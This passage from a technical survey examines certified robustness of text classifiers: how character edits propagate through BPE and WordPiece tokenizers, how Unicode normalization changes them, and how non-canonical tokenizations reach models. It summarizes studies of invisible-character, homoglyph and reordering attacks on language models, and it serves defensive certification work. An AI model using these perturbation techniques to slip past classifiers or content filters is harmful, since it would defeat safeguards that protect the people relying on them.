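If the only rule joins a with b, the string "ab" is one token. Inserting "c" gives "acb", which splits into the three tokens a, c and b. The label distance is 3, from one replacement and two insertions.

A second rule can make this worse. Suppose the rules join a with a and then aa with aa. Eleven a's become aaaa, aaaa, aa, a. Inserting a b after the third a gives aa, a, b, aaaa, aaaa. Turning one list into the other takes at least five token edits.

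Nidhögg proved that under the ordering condition, one character edit changes the token sequence by at most (*m* + 1)(*m* + 2)/2 token edits, where *m* is the number of rules. The proof compares the tokenizations of the original and the edited string after each rule's pass. At every stage, the two lists consist of blocks that agree, separated by clusters that differ:

1. Before the first pass there is one cluster, of size 1, which contains the edited character.
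2. If there are *c* clusters, a pass increases their total size by at most *c* + 1.
3. A pass can add at most one new cluster, and only a self-pair rule can add one.

So there are at most *i* clusters before the *i*th pass, and that pass adds at most *i* + 1 to their total size. After *m* passes, the total is at most 1 + 2 + 3 + … + (*m* + 1), which equals the bound.

For one rule the bound is 3, as in the example. For two rules it is 6, but the true maximum for a two-letter alphabet is 5. Nidhögg computed the maximum over all such lists of one to five rules as 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11. These equal 2*m* + 1, but at six rules one merge list reaches 14 instead of 13. For large *m*, the worst lists reach about *m*²/10, so no proof that uses only the number of rules and their order can improve the bound by more than a factor of about five.

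Knowing more about the rules helps. The next table applies Nidhögg's formulas to a list of 50,000 rules that meets the ordering condition.

| What else is known about the rules | Upper bound on *C* |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,250,075,001 |
| 244 of them are self-pairs, as in GPT-2 | 12,270,111 |
| None of them is an effective self-pair | 75,001 |

The first and second bounds are too large to be useful in practice. A text of *n* bytes has at most *n* tokens, so the label distance between two versions of a text can't exceed the length in bytes of the longer version. A bound of 12 million therefore adds no information about a text shorter than 12 megabytes.

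A certificate needs the exact constant for the particular merge list. Nidhögg gives a method for computing this constant and applies it to small lists, but reports no value for GPT-2. The method's running time grows exponentially with the constant and with the length of the longest token, and the program that builds the underlying graph runs out of memory somewhere beyond GPT-2's first 800 rules.

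### A merge list with no finite constant

Without the ordering condition, *C* can be infinite. Nidhögg's example has six rules, in this order of priority:

1. a with a
2. a with b
3. a with ab
4. b with aab
5. aab with b
6. aa with b

Rules 4 and 5 use the token aab, which is produced by rule 6, a later rule in the list. The string "aabb" first becomes aa, b, b. Rule 6 then gives aab, b, and rule 5 gives aabb. With an extra b at the front, rule 6 gives b, aab, b. Rules 4 and 5 could then both apply, but rule 4 has priority, so the result is baab, b.

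The leftover b shifts the next block in the same way. If "aabb" repeats *n* times, the original tokens are *n* copies of aabb, and the new ones are *n* copies of baab followed by b. The label distance is *n* + 1, which grows without limit.

This list meets Berglund and van der Merwe's original condition, because rule 3 also produces aab and comes early enough. Nidhögg notes that their proofs need the stronger ordering condition, which they added in a revised version of their paper.

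GPT-2's merge list meets the ordering condition, as do the lists that Nidhögg derived for cl100k and o200k. Llama 3's tokenizer does not fully meet it, because for some strings a high-priority merge becomes possible only after a lower-priority one has produced a token that it needs. The derived list in the table meets the condition, but its results differ from those of the tokenizer's own merge procedure on 110 of 127,744 tokens. The quadratic bound is therefore proven for the derived list but not for the tokenizer itself. A polynomial-time test can decide whether *C* is finite for any given merge list.

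### From token edits to character edits

Suppose a verifier has proved that the network gives the same label to every token sequence within edit distance *r* of *T*(*x*), the tokens of the original string. Suppose also that *C* is finite. An attacker who makes *k* character edits can make them one at a time, and each changes the token sequence by at most *C* token edits. By the triangle inequality, the final sequence is within *kC* of the original. The certificate covers it if *kC* is at most *r*, so it covers every string within

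⌊*r*/*C*⌋

character edits, where the brackets mean rounding down. With *r* = 5 and *C* = 2, for example, it covers two character edits. *C* is a Lipschitz constant, the kind of number that researchers working on character-level certificates have asked for. With the best bound for GPT-2, a certificate would need a radius of 12,270,111 tokens to guarantee anything about a single edit.

The constant is small when each token is a whole word. If a program splits a text only at spaces, *C* is 2:

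- Changing, adding or removing a letter within a word replaces that word. If the letter was the whole word or becomes a new one, the edit deletes or inserts a word. Each of these is one word edit.
- Inserting a space inside a word, or replacing one of its inner letters by a space, turns one word into two. This takes one replacement and one insertion.
- Deleting a lone space between two words, or replacing it by a letter, turns two words into one. This takes one replacement and one deletion.
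- Adding or removing a space next to another space changes no word.

The constant can't be lower than 2, because deleting one space turns "I hate this so much!" into "Ihate this so much!", which has one word fewer and contains a new word, "Ihate". Replacing rare words with an unknown-word symbol can't increase the distance, so the constant is also at most 2 for a whole-word vocabulary.

If the program also separates punctuation marks, as BERT's pre-tokenizer does, *C* rises to 3. For example, typing a comma inside "hate" splits one piece into three ("ha", "," and "te").

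The rule applies directly to certificates over word edits, such as CERT-ED's. A radius of 3 words covers any single character edit. It covers three character edits if none of them adds, removes or replaces a space, because each such edit affects at most one word.

A certificate for substitutions alone does not convert in this way, because substitutions never change the length of a sequence. Edit distance can be the wrong measure even when the number of tokens stays the same. Moving a space turns "I hate this so much" into "Ihate this so mu ch". Both versions have five words, and the word-level edit distance is four, as the rule predicts for two character edits with *C* = 2. But all five positions now hold a different word, so a certificate that allows any four of the five words to change would not cover this string.

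### Bytes, code points and words

The conversion also depends on what counts as a character. GPT-2's merge rules start from bytes, so a bound on *C* for its merge list applies per byte edit. The table gives the size of five changes in three units, where a word is any text between ordinary spaces.

| Change | Code-point edits | Byte edits | Word edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Latin a in "hate" becomes a Cyrillic а | 1 | 2 | 1 |
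| A zero-width space (U+200B) appears inside "hate" | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| The single code point ç in "façade" becomes c and a combining cedilla | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| The first space in "I hate this so much!" disappears | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| A spiral-eyed face emoji, standing alone, disappears | 3 | 11 | 1 |

The Latin a is the byte 61 in hexadecimal and the Cyrillic letter is D0 B0, so changing the first to the second replaces one byte and inserts another. The zero-width space is E2 80 8B, so adding it inserts three bytes. If the splitting program treats this space as a separator, "hate" becomes two words and the last entry in that row becomes 2.

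A radius of 3 bytes thus covers one zero-width space or one Cyrillic letter, but not two Cyrillic letters, whereas a radius of 3 code points covers any three such changes. UTF-8 uses at most four bytes per code point, so one code-point edit takes at most four byte edits, and a byte radius of *R* covers at least ⌊*R*/4⌋ arbitrary code-point edits. If one byte edit can cause *C* token edits, one code-point edit can therefore cause up to 4*C* token edits.

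A certificate over words also covers many strings that are far away in characters, which the conversion rule does not count.

### What pre-tokenization changes

A complete BPE tokenizer applies the merge rules to each pre-tokenized piece separately, so no merge can cross between pieces (Dalirrooyfard and Ye, *Online Tokenization with Optimal Delay in Linear Time*, 2026). Nidhögg's results for GPT-2's whole merge list omit this restriction.

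For ordinary text, the pieces keep the effect of an edit local. GPT-2's pre-tokenizer cuts text into runs of letters, digits or other symbols, each with at most one leading space, and treats runs of spaces and contractions such as 's separately. In "I hate this so much!", the edit that can change the most tokens replaces the space between "hate" and "this" with a letter. This creates a piece of ten bytes, counting the leading space, which can produce at most ten tokens. Any single edit that uses only ASCII characters therefore causes at most ten token edits in this sentence, instead of 12 million.

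A radius of ten is still too large for a sentence of six pieces, because the certificate would also have to cover "I love this so much!". The bound is crude because it assumes that the tokenizer breaks the new piece into single bytes.

Pre-tokenization does not always limit how far token boundaries move. GPT-2's pre-tokenizer does not limit the length of a run of letters, so a thousand l's form one piece, and adding another l in front changes which token covers each of them. Nidhögg notes that a pre-tokenizer limits movement within its pieces only if it limits their length.

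Even when pieces are short, one edit can change any number of tokens if the piece boundaries depend on earlier text. For example, a pre-tokenizer that cuts runs of digits into groups of three from the left, with a vocabulary that contains every three-digit number, turns "123123123" into three copies of 123. Inserting a 3 in front changes the tokens to 312, 312, 312, 3. None of the original tokens remains, and with *n* groups the label distance is *n* + 1. A pre-tokenizer can therefore make *C* infinite even when the merge rules have a finite constant.

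### WordPiece and other longest-match tokenizers

BERT's tokenizer, WordPiece, splits each word without merge rules. It repeatedly takes the longest vocabulary item that matches the start of the remaining letters (Song, Salcianu and colleagues, 2020, *Fast WordPiece Tokenization*). If no item matches, the whole word becomes a single unknown token. In one of the paper's examples, "abcdz" becomes the four tokens a, ##b, ##c and ##dz, where ## marks a piece that continues a word. The same vocabulary can't tokenize "abcd", so deleting the z replaces four tokens with one unknown token, a label distance of 4.

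Longest-match tokenizers can also have an infinite constant if words may be arbitrarily long. With the vocabulary a, b, ab and ba, adding a "b" to the front of "abab" changes the tokens from [ab, ab] to [ba, ba, b]. As with the digits, the distance grows with the number of repetitions.

In *Certified Splitting* (2026), Nidhögg gives a way to prove that an edit changes token boundaries only within a limited stretch of text. Some short byte sequences force a token to start at a fixed place wherever they occur, and Nidhögg calls this place an anchor. For example, if a space can only be the first character of a vocabulary item, every space starts a token. If one byte is replaced and the tokenizer can process both the original and edited strings completely, boundaries can move only between the nearest anchors in the unchanged text on either side of the edit.

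Anchors were common in the 16-kilobyte part of a JSON benchmark file that Nidhögg tested. The test used the first 4,096 merges of GPT-2's vocabulary, but with longest matching instead of BPE. With anchor patterns collected from neighbouring text, the data had about 609 anchors per kilobyte, and the longest stretch without one was 35 bytes. With a smaller vocabulary trained on the same file, it had 209 per kilobyte, and the longest stretch was 60 bytes. An edit in such text can move only nearby token boundaries, but these figures do not apply to GPT-2's actual tokenizer, which uses merge rules.

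### Finding the exact change for one text

The worst case over all strings matters less if an engineer can compute how edits affect a particular text. For the running example, a program can tokenize all 1,880 single-character substitutions and record the largest label distance from the original. A certificate with a radius at least that large covers all 1,880 strings, whatever the value of *C*. For two edits, the program must check about 1.7 million strings or use a constant that holds for both the original and every string one edit away.

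Berglund and van der Merwe show how to avoid tokenizing each variant from scratch. Their method keeps the tokens that lie entirely before or after the edit and tokenizes only the gap between them. It then retokenizes the gap with more and more neighbouring tokens included, until the tokens at both ends come out unchanged. The result is always correct, but in the worst case the method processes the whole text.

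Faster algorithms exist for text that grows at the end. Jiang and Gong (2026), in *Incremental BPE Tokenization*, store the last token of every prefix, which is enough to recover the tokenization of any prefix. Each new byte takes time proportional to at most log² *t*, where *t* is the length of the longest token. Verma and Ying (2026), in *Component-Weighted Centroid Search for Exact Incremental BPE*, reduced this to log *t*. For a variant with a typo in the middle, the algorithm can reuse the stored results up to the typo but has to reprocess everything after it. These results make it faster to measure the effect of an edit, but they don't limit how large that effect can be.

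Another approach represents all the variants at once. A finite-state transducer is a machine with a fixed number of states that reads one sequence and writes another. *Tokenization as Finite-State Transduction* (Cognetta and Okazaki, 2024) shows that both BPE and WordPiece can be written as finite-state transducers, which is surprising for BPE because its merges don't run from left to right. Given an automaton that accepts a set of strings, the paper's construction produces an automaton that accepts exactly the canonical tokenizations of those strings. For example, with the string "abaab" and the vocabulary a, b, ab and aba, the longest-match version accepts only the segmentation "aba, ab" and rejects others such as "ab, a, ab".

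An automaton can also represent the set of strings within a given edit distance of *x*, so the construction would give exactly the token sequences that a certificate has to cover, without the extra ones that a worst-case constant would allow. For BPE, it takes time polynomial in the sizes of the vocabulary and the string automaton. Cognetta and Okazaki developed it to make language models produce output in a required format, so a certificate would still need a verifier for the network that can handle token sequences of different lengths.

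## How deployed tokenizers and models treat Unicode changes

Normalization, an optional rewriting step before tokenization, can make a changed string identical to the original or turn one changed character into many, depending on the character and the rewriting rules. Most of these rules come from the Unicode standard.

### The four normalization forms

Annex 15 of the standard describes four normalization forms. To compute one of them, NFD, a program replaces every composed character with its parts, so that ç becomes c and a combining cedilla, and then sorts the combining marks after each letter into a fixed order. Sorting is necessary because a q with one dot above and one below looks the same whichever dot comes first in the string. NFC adds a final step that rejoins letters and marks where the standard has a composed character for them. Under either form, canonically equivalent strings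 such as the two spellings of "façade" become identical.

NFKD and NFKC follow the same steps but also replace compatibility characters, which are variants of other characters that may look different. They split the ligature ﬁ into f and i, turn the single character Ⅳ into the letters I and V, and replace the full-width letters found in East Asian text with ordinary ones. Some replacements change the meaning, such as 2⁵ becoming 25, so the Unicode Consortium warns against applying NFKC or NFKD blindly to arbitrary text. Its FAQ page, *Normalization*, recommends NFC for general text and NFKC for identifiers such as user names, especially where security matters.

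All four Unicode normalization forms leave ASCII text unchanged, so they don't correct ordinary keyboard typos. None of the 1,880 single-character variants of "I hate this so much!" is identical to the original after normalization.

### Case and invisible characters

Chapter 3 of the Unicode Standard defines a more aggressive operation, NFKC_Casefold, for comparing identifiers. It removes case differences, makes the same replacements as NFKC, deletes all "default-ignorable" characters and converts the result to NFC. According to the Unicode Consortium's list of character properties, software should not display default-ignorable characters unless it specifically supports them. They include the zero-width space and the soft hyphen, which marks where a word may break at the end of a line.

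Of the 1,880 variants, NFKC_Casefold makes 15 identical to the original, one for each letter that can switch between capital and lowercase.

Programmers can easily confuse this operation with ordinary case folding followed by NFKC, which keeps invisible characters. Daurnimator (2016), in *Incorrect NFKC case folding*, reported a bug in the libunistring library because its case-folding function, with NFKC switched on, did not delete a soft hyphen. The function performed the ordinary operation. An engineer who assumed that it deletes soft hyphens would wrongly claim that a certificate covers them.

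Deleting invisible characters can also change a word's meaning. Persian uses the zero-width non-joiner (U+200C) to keep two letters from connecting. In an example from the Unicode Consortium's security standard, Technical Standard 39, the same six Persian letters mean "names of" without this character and "a letter" with it. A classifier that deletes the character receives the same input for both.

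### Look-alikes

None of these operations turns a Cyrillic а into a Latin a, because the standard treats them as different letters that happen to share a shape. Technical Standard 39 has a separate table of confusable characters. It gives each listed character a prototype, which is a character or short sequence that represents everything with the same appearance. For text that runs from left to right, a program computes the "skeleton" of a string in four steps:

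1. Convert the string to NFD.
2. Delete all default-ignorable characters.
3. Replace each character with its prototype, if the table lists one.
4. Convert the result to NFD again.

Two strings are confusable if they have the same skeleton. For example, "pаypаl" with two Cyrillic letters has the skeleton "paypal".

Skeletons are meant for comparison and make poor input for a language model. The table replaces capital I with l and m with rn, so the running example becomes "l hate this so rnuch!". A network trained on ordinary English would receive unfamiliar tokens. A classifier trained on skeletons instead would confuse some words that readers can distinguish, such as "modem" and "modern", which both have the skeleton "rnodern".

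Part of the problem is that testing for equal skeletons treats similarity as transitive. If one string looks like a second, and the second looks like a third, the first and third also count as confusable. The Consortium acknowledges that this makes the test too inclusive in some cases.

The confusables table and NFKC map 31 characters to different targets, according to paultendo's *confusable detection without nfkc*. One is ſ, the long s of old printed books, which becomes s under NFKC but f in the table. The word "ſit" therefore becomes "sit" under NFKC and "fit" under the table, so a program that applies both has to specify the order.

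Software can also reject suspicious strings instead of rewriting them. A rule against mixing Latin and Cyrillic letters in one word would stop "pаypаl", but not "ѕсоре", which is entirely Cyrillic. The certificate no longer has to guarantee a label for a rejected string, but the system may also reject legitimate text.

The table compares the effects of these operations on five changes. "Yes" means that the original and the changed string become identical.

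| Change | NFC or NFD | NFKC | NFKC_Casefold | Skeleton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composed é becomes e and a combining accent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Full-width letter replaces an ordinary one | No | Yes | Yes | Only if the confusables table lists it |
| Cyrillic а replaces Latin a | No | No | No | Yes |
| Zero-width space appears inside a word | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Soft hyphen appears inside a word | No | No | Yes | Yes |

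### What four tokenizers do

Deployed tokenizers use these operations selectively, and some use none.

BERT's uncased tokenizer deletes control and format characters, including the zero-width space and the soft hyphen. It then converts the text to lowercase, decomposes it as in NFD and deletes the combining marks. This removes the difference between the two spellings of é, and between é and e. It does not change full-width letters into ordinary ones, because NFD keeps them.

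SentencePiece, the tokenizer used by models such as T5 and XLM-R, applies NFKC by default, with extra rules for spaces and control characters. One rule replaces a zero-width space with an ordinary space. If someone inserts a zero-width space in the middle of "hate", readers see no change, but the model receives "ha te".

The GPT-2 and Llama 3 tokenizers do not normalize their input, and neither does tiktoken, the program OpenAI released for its later vocabularies. So all the changes in the table reach their merge rules.

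| Change | BERT uncased | SentencePiece default | GPT-2, tiktoken, Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composed é becomes e and a combining accent | Erased | Erased | Kept |
| Full-width letter replaces an ordinary one | Kept | Erased | Kept |
| Cyrillic а replaces Latin a | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Zero-width space appears inside a word | Erased | Becomes an ordinary space | Kept |
| Soft hyphen appears inside a word | Erased | Kept | Kept |

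No tokenizer in the table erases the Cyrillic letter. A certificate can therefore cover look-alikes only if its perturbation set includes them or the system maps or rejects them before tokenization.

Without normalization, an invisible change can also alter where the pre-tokenizer splits text. GPT-2's pre-tokenizer groups consecutive letters, but Unicode does not classify combining marks as letters. "Façade" is therefore one piece when ç is a single character, but three pieces ("fac", the cedilla and "ade") when ç is written as c plus a combining cedilla. A zero-width space inside "hate" also produces three pieces.

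Implementations of the same tokenizer may differ in these details, and an application may rewrite text before the tokenizer receives it. An engineer can check for both by sending the five changes through the whole deployed system and comparing the token numbers.

Programs that count words also disagree about unusual characters. Di Cristofaro gives an example sentence with an emoji and the word "LOVE" spelled in look-alike letters. A person would count eight words, but one program for analysing collections of text counted nine and two others counted thirteen. A certificate whose radius is measured in words must therefore specify which program splits the text.

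### How normalization extends a certificate

A classifier that normalizes its input gives the same label to all strings with the same normal form, so a certificate that covers one of them covers them all without extra verification.

The added strings can be far from the original in edit distance. Writing "I hate this so much!" entirely in full-width characters, including the spaces and the exclamation mark, replaces all 20 code points and increases the length from 20 to 60 bytes, but NFKC restores the original sentence. With BERT's uncased tokenizer, a writer could add any number of soft hyphens without changing the tokens.

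Such an extension can reduce accuracy, because the classifier can no longer distinguish the merged strings. BERT's accent removal, for example, makes "résumé" and "resume" identical. Verified accuracy shows whether losing the distinction matters for a given task, but only if the test set includes texts that depend on it.

Applying the same Unicode normalization form twice gives the same result as applying it once, and NFC followed by NFKC gives the same result as NFKC alone. A website can therefore convert messages to NFC before sending them to a SentencePiece model that applies NFKC without invalidating the model's certificate. GPT-2's tokenizer does not normalize text, so the same conversion can change its input, and a certificate for the whole system has to include that step.

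Lowercasing does not replace Unicode normalization. The letter Å can be encoded as one code point or as a capital A followed by a combining ring. Lowercasing turns the first into the single code point å and the second into a lowercase a followed by a combining ring, so the two strings remain different.

### How normalization can multiply an edit

U+FDFA is a single character for an Arabic phrase of blessing. The Unicode Consortium's *Arabic Presentation Forms-A* (2025) lists its compatibility decomposition as fifteen letters and three spaces. NFKC thus replaces one code point with 18, and the character's UTF-8 encoding grows from 3 bytes to 33. The Consortium's FAQ gives the same worst-case expansion factors, 18 in code points and 11 in bytes. For NFC, the largest expansion factor is 3.

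A certificate for the normalized string may not hold at the same radius for the raw string. Inserting U+FDFA is one code-point edit before NFKC and 18 edits after it, so a certificate for 17 edits to the normalized string would not cover this insertion.

The expansion also affects certificates over words. Suppose a program applies NFKC before it splits text at spaces, and someone inserts U+FDFA in the middle of "hate". The three spaces in the expansion turn one word into four, which amounts to four word edits (one replacement and three insertions). A certificate with a radius of 3 word edits doesn't cover this insertion, although it would cover any single character edit without normalization.

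The problem arises only if the text is normalized before CERT-ED's splitting program runs. If the program splits the raw string instead, the same insertion changes only one word. The model may expand the character later, but the certificate doesn't depend on how the text is processed after the split.

Sorting combining marks can have an even larger effect. For example, a string might contain the letter a followed by *n* dots above, then the letter b followed by *n* dots below. Normalization doesn't move marks past a letter, so the two groups of dots stay in order. Deleting the b puts all the dots after the a, so the normalizer moves the dots below in front of the dots above. One deletion in the raw string therefore causes about 2*n* edits in the normalized string, and *n* can be any number. This applies to all four normalization forms, so none has a finite worst-case constant over all strings.

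No language uses very long runs of combining marks. A certificate for an ordinary English review is safe from large rearrangements, because the review contains few combining marks and each edit can add only a few more. Large rearrangements become a problem when an engineer wants one constant that holds for every possible input. Unicode Annex 15 defines the Stream-Safe Text Format, which allows at most 30 combining marks in a row. If the system rejects strings that exceed this limit, an edit can rearrange only a limited number of marks.

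The four Unicode normalization forms leave ASCII text unchanged, so one ASCII edit to an ASCII text is still one edit after normalization. A certificate restricted to keyboard typos therefore needs no correction, but its issuer has to state the restriction.

### Joining strings and changing versions

Joining two normalized strings can produce an unnormalized one. For example, "cafe" is in NFC, and so is a combining acute accent on its own. Joined together, they spell "café" with the e and the accent as separate characters, which NFC would replace with the single character é.

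When a server receives a long message in parts, the boundary can fall between an e and its combining accent. Normalizing each part separately then leaves them as two characters, while normalizing the complete message joins them into one. GPT-2's tokenizer produces different tokens in the two cases, so a certificate for one procedure doesn't automatically hold for the other.

The remedy is to normalize after joining. The program only has to reprocess a few characters around the boundary, because joining two normalized strings affects no others. Cutting a normalized string is always safe, since every piece is also normalized.

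A difference between Unicode versions can have a similar effect. The Unicode Consortium guarantees that any two versions from 4.1 onward normalize a string the same way if both include all its characters. But if the verified system uses an older version than the deployed one, it may leave a newly added character unchanged while the deployed system decomposes it.

Annex 15 describes a stricter process that stops with an error on any character missing from its version of Unicode. A string that passes will never change when it is later normalized to the same form. An engineer can use this process to keep such characters out of the system, and then exclude them from the perturbation set.

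The guarantee does not cover the confusables table or the set of default-ignorable characters, and both may change between versions. Skeletons computed with different versions of the table are therefore not comparable. The Consortium does keep NFKC_Casefold stable for the characters it allows in default identifiers. A certificate that depends on the table or the set should name the version of the Unicode data.

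Even two programs that use the same Unicode version can normalize text differently if one has a bug. Unicode 16.0 added composed characters in three scripts, including Kirat Rai, that can change under NFC when certain characters come before them. Annex 15 warns that programs with shortcuts based on older assumptions may normalize these characters incorrectly. The Consortium publishes a test file for finding such errors, and an engineer can run it on both the verified and the deployed software.

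### Experiments with changes that readers can't see

*Bad Characters* (Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) tested language models on text that had been changed without altering its appearance. The changes used invisible characters, homoglyphs, control characters that reorder the displayed text, and control characters that hide part of it. The tasks included machine translation, toxic comment detection, and deciding whether one sentence implies another, and the models tested included commercial systems from Google and Microsoft. A single change could significantly reduce a model's performance, and three were enough to break most of the models. These models are now several generations old, but the results showed that failures can occur at a very small edit distance.

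Some of these changes are harder to normalize than others. Deleting an invisible character restores the original string, but deleting a control character that reverses the display leaves the letters stored in reverse order, which is how the model reads them. A program must put the text into display order before deleting the control, as Technical Standard 39 specifies for comparing strings that contain such controls. Similarly, if a backspace character hides a letter from readers, deleting only the backspace leaves the extra letter in the model's input.

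Boucher and colleagues also considered a defence that avoids these separate rules by rendering the text as an image and converting it back into a string with character recognition. For a certificate, this acts as another normalizer, because two strings that produce exactly the same image give the same recognized text and therefore the same label. The guarantee depends on the font and rendering software, and recognition errors can reduce accuracy on ordinary text.

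Wen, Zhu and Chen (2024), in *What You See Is Not Always What You Get*, applied the same four kinds of change to computer code. They gave three GPT models a program and a description from LeetCode, a collection of programming exercises, and asked whether the two matched. All three models were vulnerable, to different degrees, and performed worse as the number of changes increased. The oldest was a June 2023 version of GPT-3.5. Because the experiment tested older models, its percentages can't be assumed to hold for those of late 2026.

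The changes were also much larger than those in most certificates. Wen and colleagues altered 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 percent of the characters, beginning at the start of the program. In a 500-character program, even the smallest level meant inserting 100 invisible characters. A failure at that level does not show whether one or two insertions would have been enough.

The same percentage can mean a different edit distance for each kind of change. At the 20 percent level, a twenty-character string would receive four invisible characters, which is four code-point edits or twelve byte edits. Hidden deletions add a letter and a backspace for each affected character, which makes eight edits in either unit. A comparison at equal percentages therefore can't establish which kind of change is the most harmful per edit.

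Wen and colleagues used only look-alike characters that Unicode lists as intentionally sharing a shape. They left out the larger set of commonly confused characters because how similar those look depends on the font. Robustness measured on the smaller set does not guarantee robustness to the larger one.

The scoring makes the results harder to interpret. The correct answer to every question was "Yes", because each description belonged to its program, so a model that always answered "Yes" would have scored 100 percent. The altered program looks the same as the original to a human reader, but a compiler reads the stored characters and would usually reject a program whose first half is backwards. A "No" is therefore also ambiguous, since the model may have failed to recover the text a person sees, or it may have correctly detected that the stored code no longer works.

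The reported confidence figures need similar care, because they combine the model's certainty with its accuracy. Each correct answer contributes its confidence minus the average confidence for unaltered code, while each wrong answer contributes −100. Suppose the average for unaltered code is 90, and a model gives eight correct answers, each with a confidence of 85, and two wrong ones. The average contribution is −24, so the reported confidence is 90 − 24 = 66.

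### What tests can establish

If a single changed string gets a different label from the original, no valid certificate can cover both. The test doesn't have to be representative, and it doesn't matter how the tester found the string. If an existing certificate covers both strings, either its proof has an error or the deployed system differs from the verified one. Tests of Unicode changes help find such differences because a missing normalization step can go unnoticed on ordinary text.

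A test without failures is much weaker evidence. Suppose a tester draws 300 random strings from the roughly 1.7 million that differ from the running example in two characters, and the label never changes. The tester can then be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 1 percent of the 1.7 million strings change the label. But that could still be nearly 17,000 strings, and an attacker needs only one. The test also doesn't cover other kinds of changes, such as invisible characters.

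A program can check every possible replacement of a single character in a short text, even when the new character can be any Unicode code point. UTF-8 can encode 1,112,064 code points, so a twenty-character sentence has about 22 million such replacements, compared with 1,880 using an English keyboard. The program normalizes and tokenizes every variant, then runs the network once for each distinct token sequence, so it needs fewer runs when the normalizer merges more variants. If every run gives the original label, the prediction is certified against all single-character replacements. Two replacements produce about 235 trillion strings, which is too many to check one by one.

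## Experiments with different tokenizations of the same string

A non-canonical tokenization encodes the same string with different tokens, so it changes the network's input but not the text's code points or appearance. The Unicode changes in the previous section also keep the text's appearance, but they alter its code points.

Most strings can be split into tokens in a huge number of ways. A string of *n* characters has *n* − 1 gaps between characters, and each gap may or may not be a token boundary. If every substring were a token, there would be 2ⁿ⁻¹ segmentations, which is 16 for a five-letter word and 524,288 for "I hate this so much!". Real vocabularies contain only some substrings, but Geh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report in *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* that their abstract still has more than 10²⁶⁷ segmentations under the vocabulary of Meta's Llama 2.

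### A graph of all segmentations

A small graph can represent all of these segmentations. Each node is a position in the string, and each edge is a token that leads from one position to a later one. The drawing shows the graph for "lower", with a toy vocabulary of its five letters and the tokens lo, low, er and we.

```
+----------low----------+------er-------+
|                       |               |
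0---l---1---o---2---w---3---e---4---r---5
|               |               |
+------lo-------+------we-------+
```

Every path from node 0 to node 5 spells "lower". If the tokenizer outputs low, er, the canonical tokenization is the path along the top. A program counts the paths by working backwards from node 5. Node 4 has one path to the end, node 3 has two, and nodes 2 and 1 have three each. From node 0, the tokens l, lo and low lead to nodes 1, 2 and 3, so "lower" has 3 + 3 + 2 = 8 segmentations.

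A program can also use the counts to pick one of the eight segmentations uniformly at random. It starts with l, lo or low with probability 3/8, 3/8 and 2/8 respectively, and chooses each later token in the same way. The amount of computation depends on the number of edges in the graph, not the number of paths. If no token is longer than *t* characters, a string of *n* characters has at most *nt* edges, so even the graph for a text with 10²⁶⁷ segmentations fits easily in memory.

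### How such sequences reach a model

Users can't produce a non-canonical sequence by typing, but some interfaces accept token numbers directly, which lets the sender choose the segmentation. OpenAI's *Create completion*, the manual for an interface to some of its older models, allows a prompt to be either text or an array of tokens. vLLM, a program for running language models, offers the same choice. According to vLLM's *LLM Inputs*, a text prompt goes through the tokenizer first, while a token prompt is a list of numbers for the model itself.

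Language models also generate non-canonical sequences, because they give every token some probability at each step. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues found such sequences in 5% to 29% of German outputs from two open models, depending on the model and task (*Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service*, 2025). In one translation, Qwen2.5-7B produced the same German sentence with 26 tokens in one run and 28 in another.

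Chatzi and colleagues also proved that a non-canonical sequence stays non-canonical whatever tokens follow it. The proof covers BPE, WordPiece and Unigram, a tokenizer that picks the most probable segmentation. If a chat application adds the model's replies to the conversation as token IDs, a single non-canonical word keeps the conversation's token sequence non-canonical from then on.

A third cause is text that arrives in pieces. *Are you going to finish that?* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a prompt ending in "processin". Its last tokens are "process" and "in", so adding a "g" spells with three tokens a word that is normally one. A small Llama 3.2 model gave "g" a probability of 0.2%, because "processing" was always a single token in its training data.

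Such cuts also occur at natural word boundaries. Chinese has no spaces between words, and in the seven tokenizers that Xu and colleagues examined, 14% to 25% of Chinese word boundaries fell inside a token. They asked models to repeat a sentence in Chinese, German or computer code, with the beginning of the answer already filled in. When that beginning ended inside a token, accuracy was 61 to 96 percentage points lower than when it ended at a token boundary, and larger models did no better. The experiment tested text continuation rather than classification, but a classifier that tokenizes each part of a message separately receives the same kind of token sequence.

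Finally, developers sometimes cause the mismatch deliberately. Some train models on random segmentations, as described below. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026) point out in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* that others remove or replace vocabulary items after training. After such a change, the new tokenizer's canonical sequences differ from those the model saw in training, and a certificate computed with the old tokenizer no longer applies to the system.

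### Edit distance zero and re-encoding

A certificate over strings covers the network *h* only on the tokenizer's output *T*(*x*), so it doesn't cover other segmentations of *x*, even though they are at edit distance zero in characters. For example, a certificate for "lower" with a radius of 100 characters doesn't guarantee the label that the network gives to the segmentation l, o, we, r.

The system can close this gap by decoding every incoming token sequence to text and tokenizing the text again. It computes *h*(*T*(*D*(*t*))), where *D*(*t*) is the string that the token sequence *t* decodes to. Every segmentation of *x* decodes to *x*, so the network always receives *T*(*x*). All segmentations therefore get the same label, without any proof about the network, and the string certificate applies again.

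Re-encoding sometimes makes a sequence longer. In an example from Vieira and colleagues, GPT-2's tokenizer turns the two tokens "Th, inging" into three, "T, hing, ing". A length limit therefore has to apply after re-encoding.

The program also has to join the pieces of a message before tokenizing them. "Processin" and "g" are each canonical on their own, so re-encoding them separately would change nothing.

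Alternatively, the system can reject non-canonical input. For BPE, the test takes little compute, because a canonical sequence stays canonical after a new token is added exactly when decoding and re-encoding the last two tokens together returns the same two tokens.

Re-encoding generated text is a problem in reinforcement learning, which adjusts the probabilities of the tokens that a model chose. vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift* describes a model that generates "HAVING" as H, AVING, while the tokenizer would encode it as HAV, ING. Training on the re-encoded version would adjust the probabilities of the wrong tokens and can make training unstable. vLLM added an option to return the generated token IDs along with the text. A developer can use these IDs for training and still send the re-encoded text to a classifier.

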